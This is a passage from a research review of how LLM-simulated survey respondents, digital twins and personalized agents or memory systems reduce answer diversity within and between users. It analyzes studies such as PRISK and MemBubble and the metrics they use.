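| Llama 3.3 70B, phrase diversity | 3.08 | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3, phrase diversity | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.38 |

Personas made the text slightly less repetitive, but making them more detailed had almost no further effect. Without a persona, the length limit lowered Llama's compression ratio from 2.77 to 2.57, about three times the effect of adding a persona. DeepSeek-V3's answers with short and detailed personas were also similar in content, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79. The similarity tended to be higher for longer prompts, perhaps because the persona has less influence when the instructions are detailed.

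This design may understate the effect of personas. Each score covers answers to 100 different prompts, with a random persona for each, so much of the variety in wording comes from the prompts. Kambhatla and colleagues had answers from every persona to every prompt, so they could have compared personas on one prompt at a time. They did not measure within-user diversity.

Personas have some effect on a model's wording. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network in which five models played different personas. From vocabulary and style alone, the researchers could identify the persona behind a text 33% of the time, 14 times the rate expected by chance. They could identify the model 92% of the time.

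The choice of personas may matter more than how detailed they are. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared random personas with a set they had evolved to be as different from each other as possible. They tested both on open-ended queries from the collection used in *Artificial Hivemind*.

| | No persona | Random personas | Personas chosen to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of answers | 0.946 | 0.864 | 0.798 |
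| Vendi Score | 1.39 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| Separation | – | 0.068 | 0.126 |

Separation is the average distance between different personas' answers minus the average distance between answers from the same persona. Unlike the other two measures, it would not rise just because every persona's answers became more random. Its increase from 0.068 to 0.126 is therefore good evidence that the more distinct personas led to larger differences between their answers.

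Separation can also rise if each persona's answers become more alike, so we also have to look at the within-persona distance. Assuming that Moon and colleagues used cosine distance and drew ten answers from each of five personas, we estimate this distance at about 0.08 for random personas and 0.10 for the more distinct ones, compared with 0.05 for answers with no persona. Under these assumptions, using a persona did not make the answers more alike.

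The most distinct personas do not make up a realistic population, and Moon and colleagues note that the set of personas that best represents people need not produce the widest range of ideas. A simulated survey needs many ordinary people who differ in less obvious ways, while a brainstorming tool can use five extreme characters.

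## Simulated survey respondents matched to real people

*The Chameleon's Limit* compared invented personas with a separate group of real people, so it could not check a persona's answers against those of a matching person. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès based every persona on a real respondent, which made this check possible. They drew 14,000 people from Round 11 of the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each person's profile had 31 attributes: their country, nine facts about their life, such as age, education and health, and 21 ratings of how much they value things like creativity, tradition or caring for nature.

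Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered, as each of these people, 15 attitude questions that the real respondents had already answered in the survey. The questions covered topics such as trust, politics, immigration, climate change and religion, and had 4 to 11 answer options. Each question went to the model in a separate call, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

### Variance in human units

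Suchecki and Florès first measured R², the share of variance in answers that the profile predicts. For people and for each model, they fitted a regression that predicts an answer from the profile's 31 attributes, then calculated R² on respondents they had left out of the fitting.

Like the ICC, R² is a share of each source's own variance, so it can be high even when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. The researchers therefore scaled R² by how much the model's answers vary compared with people's:

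profile variance in human units = R² × variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers

The measure equals R² for people, but it can exceed 1 for a model whose answers vary more than people's do. One question asked whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. GPT-5-mini's answers had 1.494 times the variance of the human answers, and the profile predicted 81.4% of the model's variance, so the measure was about 1.22. The differences between profiles in GPT-5-mini's answers were therefore larger than all the variation among the real people, for whom the measure was only 0.23.

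The table shows the averages over all 15 questions.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predicted by the profile | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

### Exaggerated differences between profiles

The profile accounts for 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. In standard deviations, the differences between profiles are about 1.8 and 1.6 times as large. Measuring only total variance would miss this, because both models' answers vary less overall than people's.

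The second row of the table measures within-group diversity, if we treat everyone with the same profile as a group. Real people who match on all 31 attributes would still disagree a great deal, because their answers also depend on experiences that the profile leaves out. One model has less than a third of this unpredicted variance, and the other has less than a fifth. Gemini's figure probably still overstates its within-group diversity, because the model ran at a temperature of zero and would give almost the same answer to everyone with a given profile. Much of its 0.255 may come from ways of combining attributes that the regression could not capture. A more flexible regression raised R² slightly for people and both models, but left the gap between them almost unchanged.

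The models magnified real differences between profiles and also added others. Suchecki and Florès used the human regression to estimate the expected human answer for each profile. These expected answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with Gemini's answers, 0.55 with GPT-5-mini's and 0.44 with the real people's own. From the correlations for each question and the models' variances, we can estimate that about 0.32 of Gemini's 0.617 and 0.20 of GPT-5-mini's 0.468 follow the human pattern. The rest comes from differences between profiles that the regression does not find among real people.

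Many of these extra differences come from the value ratings. Among people, country best predicted support for reducing income differences, accounting for 35.6% of the predictable variance, while the importance of equal treatment accounted for 14.1%. In GPT-5-mini's answers, equal treatment accounted for 67.0%. Both models tended to rely on the attribute closest in meaning to the question, even where country better predicted people's answers.

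To test this reliance directly, the researchers removed the three most predictive attributes for each question from 1,000 profiles. The profile variance in GPT-5-mini's answers fell by almost half, from 0.427 to 0.230. A shorter description fits more people, so the real people who match it should disagree more. But GPT-5-mini's answers became more alike, with the share of the most common answer rising from 45.1% to 55.0%.

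The models' answers were more closely tied to the profiles, but this did not make them better at predicting how individuals answered. The average correlation between a simulated person's answers and those of the matched respondent was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression trained on other people's answers reached 0.44 using the same 31 attributes.

### Three answers from each simulated person

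The main study has one answer per persona and question, so Suchecki and Florès ran a repeat test with GPT-5-mini at its default temperature of 1. They asked 1,000 personas each question three times, in separate calls, which gave 45,000 answers. The average ICC was 0.825, and all three answers matched in 57.9% of cases. The variance between repeated answers for one persona was 0.098 in human units.

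The researchers find that this 0.098, the variance from repeated calls, is only 12% of the 0.808 of human variance that the profile does not predict. This is a good argument against a survey company calling a model 100 times with one profile and treating the results as 100 different people.

The 0.098 describes how much the answers vary when one simulated person answers again, whereas the 0.808 comes mostly from comparing different people who each answered once, so the 12% does not measure lost within-user diversity.

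Suppose Ana and Chloe have identical profiles, but on a trust scale from 0 to 10, Ana always answers 3 and Chloe always answers 7. The variance between them is 4. A model that receives their shared profile and answers 4 half the time and 6 the other half has a variance of 1. By the comparison above, the model has only 25% of the human variation, yet its answers vary more than either woman's. Researchers would need repeated answers from the same people to measure how much within-user diversity a model has lost.

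### A low ICC with nearly identical answers

GPT-5-mini's repeated answers matched most often on the question about interest in politics, even though that question had the lowest ICC of the 15. A low ICC is normally a sign of unstable answers.

| Question | Variance between repeats | Total variance | ICC | Pairs of repeats that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics (4 options) | 0.045 | 0.128 | 0.645 | 92.1% |
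| Loyalty to the country's leaders (5 options) | 0.263 | 1.204 | 0.781 | 73.6% |
| Effect of immigrants on the country (11 options) | 0.092 | 0.699 | 0.868 | 48.0% |

In the main study, GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 88.6% of the 14,000 personas. Among the real respondents, 33.2% were quite interested, and 55.1% were hardly or not at all interested. Because the simulated answers differed so little between personas, the few that changed from one call to the next made up 35.5% of the remaining variance, which lowered the ICC. The answers had largely collapsed both within and across users, so the low ICC does not indicate variety for each user.

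The rate of exact matches can mislead too. On the immigration question, fewer than half the pairs matched exactly, but the ICC was high. With 11 options, moving from 6 to 7 counts as a mismatch even though the opinion has barely changed. The loyalty question had a higher ICC than the question about interest in politics, although repeated answers to the loyalty question varied almost six times as much.

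### Whether noise in people's answers explains the gap

People misread questions, choose carelessly and answer differently from one day to the next. If most of the 0.808 is this kind of noise, the profile may look like a poor predictor only because no profile could predict random answers, and the variety the models lack may not be worth adding.

To test this objection, Suchecki and Florès corrected R² by dividing it by an answer's reliability, the share of its variance that would persist if the person answered again. If 30% of the variance in people's answers is noise, reliability is 0.7 and the human R² rises from 0.192 to 0.274. At a reliability of 0.5, it rises to 0.383. GPT-5-mini's R², corrected with its own ICCs, is 0.880. The human R² would match the model's on a typical question only if reliability were as low as 0.222, which would mean that more than three-quarters of the variance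 in human answers was noise.

This objection applies less to the comparison in human units. Random noise adds to the total variance of people's answers but not to the part that the profile predicts, so the models' profile variance would still be 3.2 and 2.4 times the human value if people answered without noise.

The correction covers noise in the answers but not in the profiles. If Finn carelessly marks tradition as important, his other answers won't reflect that mistake, but the model will base its simulated answers on the rating. Errors like this make the profile look less predictive of real people's answers, and could account for some of the gap.

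The survey data contain only one answer per person, so the researchers had to assume values for human reliability. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured it using Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions and later answered some of them again. They analyzed 49 repeated questions, with about four weeks between the two answers. After they subtracted the average answer to each question, stable differences between people accounted for 61.2% of the remaining variance and noise for 38.8%.

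If answers in the European survey are about as reliable, the corrected human R² would be 0.31, still far below the model's 0.880. The same assumption allows two rough estimates that the European data alone do not. One person's repeated answers would have a variance of about 0.39 in human units, so GPT-5-mini's 0.098 would be a quarter of the human level, not 12%. About 0.42 of the human variance would be stable differences between people that the profile doesn't predict, which is the within-group diversity most worth reproducing. These figures depend on different questions in different countries having similar amounts of noise. The human level of inconsistency is also not a target for a model, since some of it is inattention.

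### Profiles with 500 answers

Perhaps 31 attributes are too few to describe a person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a digital twin of each participant by prompting GPT-4.1 with the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The participants were 1,784 people from Twin-2K-500 who returned for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to hiring algorithms. Each person's twin completed the same studies.

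The table compares these twins with versions that had less information. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the simulated and real answers, as a share of the scale. The correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, then averaged over outcomes.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the matched person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
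| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation with no personal information is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

The extra answers helped rank people but hardly improved accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins with full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by one point for each person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

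The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. As a sign of stereotyping, the researchers report that the answers of fully informed twins were closer to those of twins with only demographic facts (an average difference of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the real people (0.252). But part of this gap would arise without stereotyping, because both sets of twins come from the same model, while people's answers are widely spread and noisy. The two kinds of twins were similarly accurate, which is better evidence that the additional answers had little influence.

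The profiles may also contain limited information about these outcomes. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the full profiles and up to 650 people's actual answers to each new question, and its average correlation stayed below 0.29. A twin is therefore unlikely to match its person closely. A realistic simulated population would still need to vary as much as real people do, even if the model could not predict which person holds which view.

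### Matching the spread but not the people

Ahn and colleagues reanalyzed these twins along with simulated respondents from three other datasets. They compared each model with a baseline that predicts a person's answer to a question from the average of other participants' answers, so it makes almost the same prediction for everyone.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Spread of the model's answers (people = 1) |
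|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 0.58 |
| SocSci210, a set of social science experiments | Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 73.3 | 0.49 |
| American National Election Studies | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 0.99 |

Accuracy is out of 100, and spread is the typical ratio of standard deviations. The baseline was more accurate than the models in every dataset, although it uses no information about the individual. It has an advantage because it uses human answers to the same question, which the models did not receive.

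Whether a model's answers vary too little depends on whether it is supposed to represent a population or predict individuals. The twins' spread of 0.63 is too small for a simulated population, but still too large for good predictions. If predictions correlate at only about 0.2 with people's answers, their average squared error is lowest when their spread is about 0.2 of the human spread.

A model can reproduce the spread of people's answers without predicting which person gives which answer. Shuffling its answers among the participants, for example, would leave the spread unchanged but break the link between each answer and the person it was meant to simulate. GPT-3's answers to the election survey varied about as much as people's, but the baseline still outperformed it.

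When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human level. Ahn and colleagues checked whether the added variation matched real differences between people. They split people's stable differences into a general tendency to answer higher or lower than others and question-specific differences, such as liking jazz but disliking cilantro. In Twin-2K-500, the question-specific part made up 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points of stable variance.

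A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this part, and GPT-4.1-mini recovered about 10%. In the 19 new studies, GPT-4.1 recovered 4.3 percentage points of the variance before fine-tuning and 1.7 after. Fine-tuning made the twins worse at capturing these differences between people, but a researcher who measured only the spread would have concluded that it had nearly solved the problem.

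### One prompt for a whole identity group

The studies described so far used ratings and other structured answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, collected free text from 3,200 people in 16 American identity groups, including Black women, millennials and people with impaired vision. The questions included what it is like to belong to the group and what the person thinks about a political issue, such as immigration. For each group, the researchers compared 100 human answers with 100 from each of four models, which they told to speak from the perspective of someone with that identity.

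The study used four measures of diversity: the share of unusual words and word pairs, the average distance between embeddings, the total variance of the embeddings, and the number of categories the answers covered on a five-point scale. The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five categories in 100 answers. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns. The human answers varied more, and one participant used both he/him and they/them.

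Raising the temperature did not supply the missing variety. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and only the measure of unusual words and word pairs reached the human level.

These results have the same mismatch as the 12% in the European study. The human answers come from 100 different people, while the model's come from sampling one prompt 100 times. This is the right comparison for a company that plans to use the samples as 100 respondents. It doesn't show whether the model would vary less than a real person answering the same question repeatedly, or whether it would give similar answers for all group members if given a different profile for each. The European study comes closer to answering the second question, because its models had detailed individual profiles and still showed too little variation beyond them.

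Wang and colleagues also found that models can overemphasize an identity. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see images of crowds at the border. For comparison, the researchers had asked people outside each group to imitate its members. In 18 of 24 tests on the question of what it is like to have impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to these imitations than to answers from people with impaired vision. The same answer can therefore exaggerate how much groups differ and understate how much people within a group differ from each other.

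The four models date from 2023, and free text from newer models may be more varied. The low unpredicted variance in the 2026 survey study suggests that low within-group diversity is still a problem, at least in structured answers.

### From survey answers to open-ended text

Survey ratings, like the ADHD scores in *Stable Personas*, can hide variety in the underlying text. GPT-5-mini's 92.1% agreement on interest in politics doesn't show that it would write the same paragraph each time. Ratings can also overstate that variety, since a model could give two people different ratings and justify them with almost the same explanation.

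Some of the gap that Wang and colleagues found in the wording and embeddings of free-text answers may reflect style instead of opinion, because a single model tends to write in one style, unlike 100 different people. Their five-point categories reduce this problem but again lose detail. The judges also differed, since people categorized their own answers and GPT-3.5 categorized the models' answers.

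The prompt format in the European study may have affected how the models used the profiles. The prompt told them to play "a consumer", listed the 21 values immediately before the question, and asked for the chosen option with no explanation. Suchecki and Florès did not vary the order of the attributes, so some of the values' influence may come from their position. A model allowed to explain its answer might also mention reasons for doubt that a single rating can't express.

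Consistent answers are reasonable in an attitude survey, as they were in the moral questionnaire, so an ICC of 0.825 is not a fault in itself. The same model's answers might vary much more, or much less, when Ana asks for a dinner idea. The model also answers the survey as if it were Ana, and if it exaggerates the effect of her profile in that role, it will not necessarily do so when it gives her advice as an assistant.

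## How many options personalized assistants leave each user

An assistant can advise a user or make the choice itself, for example by ordering groceries or picking a film. In a field study and an experiment, researchers compared the choices AI agents made for people with the choices those people made themselves. They measured how unusual a person's choices are compared with other people's (interpersonal distinctiveness) and how varied one person's choices are (intrapersonal diversity).

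### Agents choosing for 1,000 Facebook users

The field study used records of 1,000 American Facebook users from an app that ran between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers drew 100 pages the user followed and arranged them in 50 random pairs. An agent using GPT-4o picked the page in each pair that the user would prefer to follow next. The generic agent received no information about the user, while the personalized agent received details such as the user's gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line summary of their status updates.

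The human baseline was a random pick from each pair. The user followed all 100 pages, so a random half is a fair sample of their taste, and neither page in a pair is a wrong answer. Any systematic difference from the random half therefore comes from how the agent chose.

Both agents chose pages that were more popular than those in the random half, which made users less distinctive. The personalized agent did this less than the generic one, but it narrowed each user's choices more. Its picks covered fewer topics, and the pages' followers had more similar personalities.

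The agents could choose only from pages the user already followed, so an agent that could pick any page might narrow people's choices more than this study shows. The researchers also dropped about 16% of the pairs because at least one agent failed to name one of the two pages. Most of these failures came from the generic agent.

### Films, books and podcasts

In the experiment, 348 people each chose at least ten films from a catalog of 150, and did the same for books and podcasts. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items for each person. Its personalized version received a 20-line description that another model had written from the person's ChatGPT history.

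The researchers scored a set of choices as distinctive if its median item was unpopular, judging by measures such as the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads. They measured intrapersonal diversity in two ways. Topical diversity is the entropy of the genres a person chose, as a share of the maximum:

topical diversity = entropy of the genres / log₂(number of genres)

Twelve films spread evenly over six genres would score 1, and twelve documentaries would score 0. The other measure is the average distance between embeddings of the items' descriptions. The researchers call it psychological diversity, although here it measures how much the descriptions differ in meaning.

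The table shows how far the agents' choices were from people's own, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Agent | Distinctiveness | Topical diversity | Psychological diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Personalized | +0.74 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.18 |

By these measures, the personalized agent preserved more of the difference between people than the generic agent did, but it left each person with a narrower selection. That selection was only slightly narrower than people's own choices, and only on one of the two measures.

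The generic agent's broader selections were not necessarily better, because an agent that knows nothing about someone can easily choose a wider range than that person wants. People's own choices were narrower than a random draw from the catalog, by 0.41 standard deviations for topics and 0.50 for descriptions, presumably because they have particular tastes.

The human baseline in this experiment is stronger than in the field study, because people and agents chose from the same catalog. The researchers also checked whether the order of the items affected people's choices, showing some people a random order, others an order a model had ranked for a general audience, and others an order ranked for them personally. Only one of nine comparisons between these orders was significant. But each person chose only once from each catalog, so the baseline does not show how much their choices would vary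 from day to day.

### Choosing one item at a time

The researchers also varied what the agents knew and whether they picked the whole set at once or one item at a time. Some agents saw the items the person had already chosen from the catalog and had to pick new ones. The table shows the effect on topical diversity compared with people's own choices.

| Information about the person | All at once | One at a time |
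|---|---|---|
| None | +0.29 | −0.80 |
| Description | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| The person's own choices | −0.04 | −1.58 |
| Both | −0.02 | −0.83 |

Diversity fell most when agents saw the person's own choices and picked one item at a time. The researchers added each new pick to the list of past choices in the next prompt, so a few early thrillers could lead to more thrillers. This feedback can't be the whole explanation, because topical diversity also fell sharply for the generic agent, which saw no earlier picks. Another possible cause is that an agent making single picks keeps taking the top item from the same genre, whereas it might balance the genres if it wrote a whole list.

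The researchers report that picking one item at a time also increased the loss of distinctiveness, though not for every agent. The agent given only the person's own choices went from 0.20 standard deviations below people's distinctiveness to 0.49 above it.

Most personalized agents also failed to give more varied selections to people whose own choices were unusually varied. The main exception was the agent that saw each person's past choices, especially when it picked everything at once. An agent could therefore match the average human diversity while giving adventurous people too little variety and cautious people too much.

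### A varied list can still be the same list every time

Distinctiveness is only an indirect measure of between-user diversity, because it depends on how popular the items are, not on whether people get different ones. An agent that picked the same twelve obscure films for everyone would still score high. The personalized agent probably gave people different lists, since it worked from different descriptions. The researchers could have tested this directly by counting how many items two people's lists shared.

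Intrapersonal diversity also differs from within-user diversity because it measures variety across many choices for one person, not across repeated answers to one request. If Ana's agent plans twelve different vegetarian dinners and returns the same plan every time she asks, its intrapersonal diversity is as high as if every plan were new.

The agents picked items one at a time, but the researchers removed each item from the catalog once it was picked, so an agent that always ranks the same film first would still end up with twelve different films. To measure within-user diversity, the researchers would have had to run each agent several times for the same person, with the full catalog each time.

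### How PRISK counts missing options

People asking for advice often want several options. PRISK, the benchmark in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measures how many useful options an answer includes. It pairs each of 50 personas with each of 100 open-ended advice questions, such as what kinds of side income are common. The researchers tested 13 models with no user information, with a profile, with memories retrieved from invented past conversations, and with both the profile and the memories.

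For each question, a language model lists every option that appears in the answers for all the personas and merges duplicates, which leaves about 20 options in what the paper calls the universal answer set. It then labels the options that would be useful to each persona and finds which options each answer contains. Three measures follow:

coverage rate = options in the answer / options in the universal set

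useful-item recall = useful options in the answer / all options useful to that user

relative coverage rate = options in the answer / options in the answer without user information

Suppose the universal set for a dinner request contains ten dishes, six of which suit Ana. Without her profile, the model lists five dishes, two of them suitable. With her profile, it lists four, three of them suitable. The coverage rate falls from 50% to 40%, so relative coverage is 80%. Useful-item recall rises from 33% to 50%, because the model dropped meat dishes and added a dish she would eat. Recall is therefore the better measure of whether personalization left her with fewer useful options.

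A fourth measure, the attribute exclusion rate, is the share of people in a group who miss a particular option that would be useful to them, minus the corresponding share among everyone else. If six of ten students miss a useful curry suggestion and one of ten other people does, the rate is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

This measure can suggest unequal treatment where there is none. Suppose the model never suggests curry, which suits all ten students but only five of the ten others. Then all the students miss a useful option and half of the others do, so the rate is again 0.5. Counting only the people whom curry suits would avoid this, since the share who miss a useful option would then be 100% in both groups.

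For the question about side income, the researchers report that young personas mostly got suggestions such as online surveys, female personas got more crafts and fewer high-level career options, and personas in poor health were less likely to get consulting. These patterns are worrying, but the evidence is tentative. The researchers tested 42 options against many attributes, so some differences would be statistically significant by chance. The personas also differ in several attributes at once, so a gap between female personas and others could partly reflect their jobs or education.

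### Recall with profiles and memories

The table gives useful-item recall for the 13 models, along with annotators' average ratings of how useful the answers were.

| User information | Average recall | Lowest and highest model | Usefulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 71.3%, 87.4% | 4.6 |
| Profile | 43.5% | 34.2%, 52.9% | 4.5 |
| Memories | 55.0% | 37.2%, 85.1% | 4.4 |
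| Both | 39.6% | 22.1%, 50.7% | 4.3 |

Adding a profile cut average recall almost in half, but the usefulness ratings hardly changed. People may have judged the options in front of them without noticing the missing ones, or the missing options may have mattered little.

The researchers also told five of the models to consider before answering whether the profile and memories were needed. Recall rose by 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points but remained far below its level without user information.

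The size of the narrowing is uncertain because two other analyses in the paper give very different figures. In a regression on 200 persona-question pairs, a profile lowered recall by 5.5 points, compared with 37.8 in the table. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall with a profile and up to three memories was 62.5% in a test of how many memories to retrieve, but 30.6% in the main results, which appear to use the same setup. The paper explains neither discrepancy, so its evidence that personalization reduces recall is stronger than its evidence that recall falls by half.

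### Whether PRISK pools its 20 samples

The researchers sampled each personalized answer 20 times, but the paper does not state how they combined the 20 answers into one score. PRISK's ability to detect collapse within users depends on how the answers were combined.

Suppose two models each answer Ana 20 times, and every answer lists three of the six dishes that suit her. The first model lists the same three every time, and the second picks three of the six at random each time. If the researchers score each answer and average the scores, both models have a recall of 50%. If they pool the options from all 20 answers before scoring, the first model stays at 50% and the second reaches almost 100%.

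Several details suggest that the researchers scored each answer separately. The instructions for finding options refer to one response, and the counts in the published examples are whole numbers, so they are probably not averages. In those examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer to one question without user information has 5 options for the first persona, then 6, 7, 8 and 9 for the next four. The persona cannot affect these answers, so one shared pool of 20 answers would have given the same count each time. Separate pools should also have given similar counts, because few new options appeared after 20 to 30 general answers in the researchers' test.

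The high recall in the main results is some evidence for pooling. Without user information, Gemini 2.5 Flash has an average recall of 77.8%, while the counts in the ten published examples would allow at most 57% on average. But those examples cover only two questions. The paper also gives conflicting sampling temperatures, 0.8 in the main text and 0.2 in the appendix. The appendix also gives 20 as the number of personas used to score recall.

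PRISK's recall is therefore not clear evidence of whether answers repeat. Reporting recall for both single answers and pooled answers would help, because if the pooled figure is barely higher, a user who asks again gets almost nothing new. Repetition matters less when each answer is a long list. Ana has far more choice if she always gets the same twelve dishes than if she always gets curry.

### Separating tailoring from lost options

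A fall in recall is a problem only if the missing options were useful to the user. In PRISK, GPT-5.1 labels each option as useful or not for each persona. Its instructions are to exclude options that are clearly impractical, harmful or irrelevant, without being too strict. For example, under these instructions consulting counts as useful for someone with a physical illness.

With such a generous standard, recall can be low just because an answer is short. For one persona in the published examples, GPT-5.1 marked 34 of 39 options as useful. The personalized answer contained 12 options, 10 of them useful, so its recall was 29%. Even if all 12 had been useful, recall would have been only 35%. Someone who knows Ana well might suggest only her four favorites out of six suitable dishes, and leaving out the other two would lower recall.

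Six people checked 34 of these annotations and agreed with GPT-5.1 about 84% of the time on average, with individual rates from 71% to 97%. They reviewed the model's labels, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had labeled the options from scratch. They also judged for invented personas, so the labels do not show what any real user would have wanted.

PRISK only partly separates the two effects. Its recall measure does not penalize a model for omitting steak when the user is vegetarian, but it penalizes omitting a weak suggestion as much as omitting an excellent one.

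In *MemBubble*, Tan and colleagues ask questions in the same category as one of the user's known preferences, but about a different situation, where that preference should not decide the answer. One user had praised the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny, and the question was which musician should represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without user information, GPT-5.6 Luna named four different musicians across ten answers. With four of the five memory systems, it named Metheny all ten times, and in some answers it chose him to represent France, although he is American.

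On average, memory systems lowered the entropy of the answers by about 34% compared with giving the model no user information. For GPT-6 Sol with the mem0 memory system, entropy fell from 1.46 to 0.67 bits, or from 2.8 effective answers to 1.6. The models and memory systems that lost more diversity also mentioned the user's known preference more often, which suggests that the preference was displacing other answers.

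The loss was smaller when the user's history contained more unrelated conversations. In a test on 200 of the questions, a system called MemoryOS reduced the number of distinct answers in ten attempts by 1.27 when the history held only the conversation with the preference, and by 0.40 when it also held up to 100 other conversations. Raising the temperature above 1 did little to restore the missing answers.

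Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people could disagree about whether a preference applies to a particular question. A person who likes Python for one kind of program may well want Python for the next. Repetition could then be good personalization, although that is hard to argue for the musician example.

### Entropy over one user's predictions

An assistant might reduce narrowing by combining a user's history with information about other people. *From Personal to Collective* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the user's history local memory and the information about others global memory. Its system, LoGo, trains a separate component for each user that balances the two.

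They tested it on tasks from LaMP, such as tagging films and writing headlines, and measured the diversity of each user's predictions:

diversity = entropy of the labels predicted for the user / log(number of possible labels)

The result is 0 if every prediction has the same label and 1 if the labels are equally common. For headlines, the labels were clusters of texts grouped by their embeddings.

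The table shows results for the quarter of users with the longest histories, whose predictions are most at risk of becoming too narrow.

| Task and version | Without global memory | With global memory |
|---|---|---|
| Film tags, basic | 0.703 | 0.736 |
| Film tags, with retrieved history | 0.745 | 0.780 |
| Headlines, basic | 0.953 | 0.962 |
| Headlines, with retrieved history | 0.951 | 0.965 |

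Global memory raised diversity slightly in every case. It also made the film tags more accurate, raising the F1 score from 0.509 to 0.604 in the basic version, so the extra diversity was probably not just noise.

This measure covers predictions for different inputs. If Finn tags ten films that have ten different correct tags, a model can produce a diverse set even if it gives each film the same tag every time it runs. The scores for headlines are close to 1, perhaps because the articles cover different subjects. Wang and colleagues do not report the entropy of the users' own tags. If Finn uses "comedy" for most of his films, a low score could match his own tagging.

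Global memory might also make users more alike, because it draws all of their predictions toward shared patterns. This would reverse the result for the film agents, where personalization made people's choices more distinctive but narrower. Wang and colleagues did not compare predictions across users, so their results cannot show whether global memory had this effect.

### What each design would reveal

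The designs differ in which kind of collapse they could detect.

| Design | Ana always gets the same answer | Everyone gets the same mix of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choosing films | No | Only indirectly, if the choices are popular |
| PRISK, answers scored singly | No | Only indirectly, if the options suit some users poorly |
| PRISK, answers pooled | Partly, if recall is low | Only indirectly, if the options suit some users poorly |
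| *MemBubble* | Yes | No, because each question has only one user history |
| LoGo's entropy measure | No | No |

PRISK may already have the data for a fuller test. With 50 personas, 100 questions and 20 samples, a complete set would contain 100,000 answers for each model and type of user information. The researchers also developed a way to label the options in each answer. They could use those labels to calculate how much the options change between one persona's answers and how much they differ between personas, without creating a new task.
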